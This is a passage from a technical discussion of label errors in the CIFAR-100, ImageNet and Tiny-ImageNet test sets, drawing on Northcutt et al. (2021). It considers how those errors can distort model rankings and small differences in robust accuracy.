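Some test images also have the wrong label. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a model's predictions to flag 2,235 suspicious labels in the CIFAR-100 test set. They showed each flagged image to five people and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. By that rule, 585 labels were wrong, or 5.85% of the test set, compared with 0.54% for CIFAR-10. For 318 of the 585, most of the five people chose the same alternative label. For another 210, no answer had a majority, perhaps because such small pictures are hard to recognise.

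Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did not change the overall rankings of 34 ImageNet models or 13 CIFAR-10 models, all apparently trained in the ordinary way. But on only the images whose labels they had corrected, NASNet fell from first of the 34 ImageNet models under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned to reproduce systematic labelling mistakes.

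A mislabelled image counts as correct under attack only if the model keeps predicting the wrong label. This should happen rarely, so wrong labels probably lower every method's robust accuracy by a similar amount. But a lead of 0.2 points is 20 images, or 3.4% of the 585 mislabelled images. A method could gain that lead by reproducing slightly more of the wrong labels, without being more robust in any useful sense.

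The closest available figures for Tiny-ImageNet are for its parent, ImageNet. Northcutt's group confirmed errors in 5.83% of ImageNet's validation labels. After experts also checked images that the model had not flagged, the group estimated that the true share was closer to 20%. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) counts 831 ImageNet training images that are exact copies of validation images but have different labels from them. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), this pattern suggests that ImageNet's makers removed duplicates only within each class.

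These figures may not apply to Tiny-ImageNet. It probably contains few of the copies with conflicting labels, because both classes would have to be among its 200, which are only a fifth of ImageNet's. Near-duplicates from the same scene or photo shoot are a more likely problem, since they can belong to a single class. Reducing the photographs to 64×64 pixels may also have made some correct labels impossible to confirm by eye.
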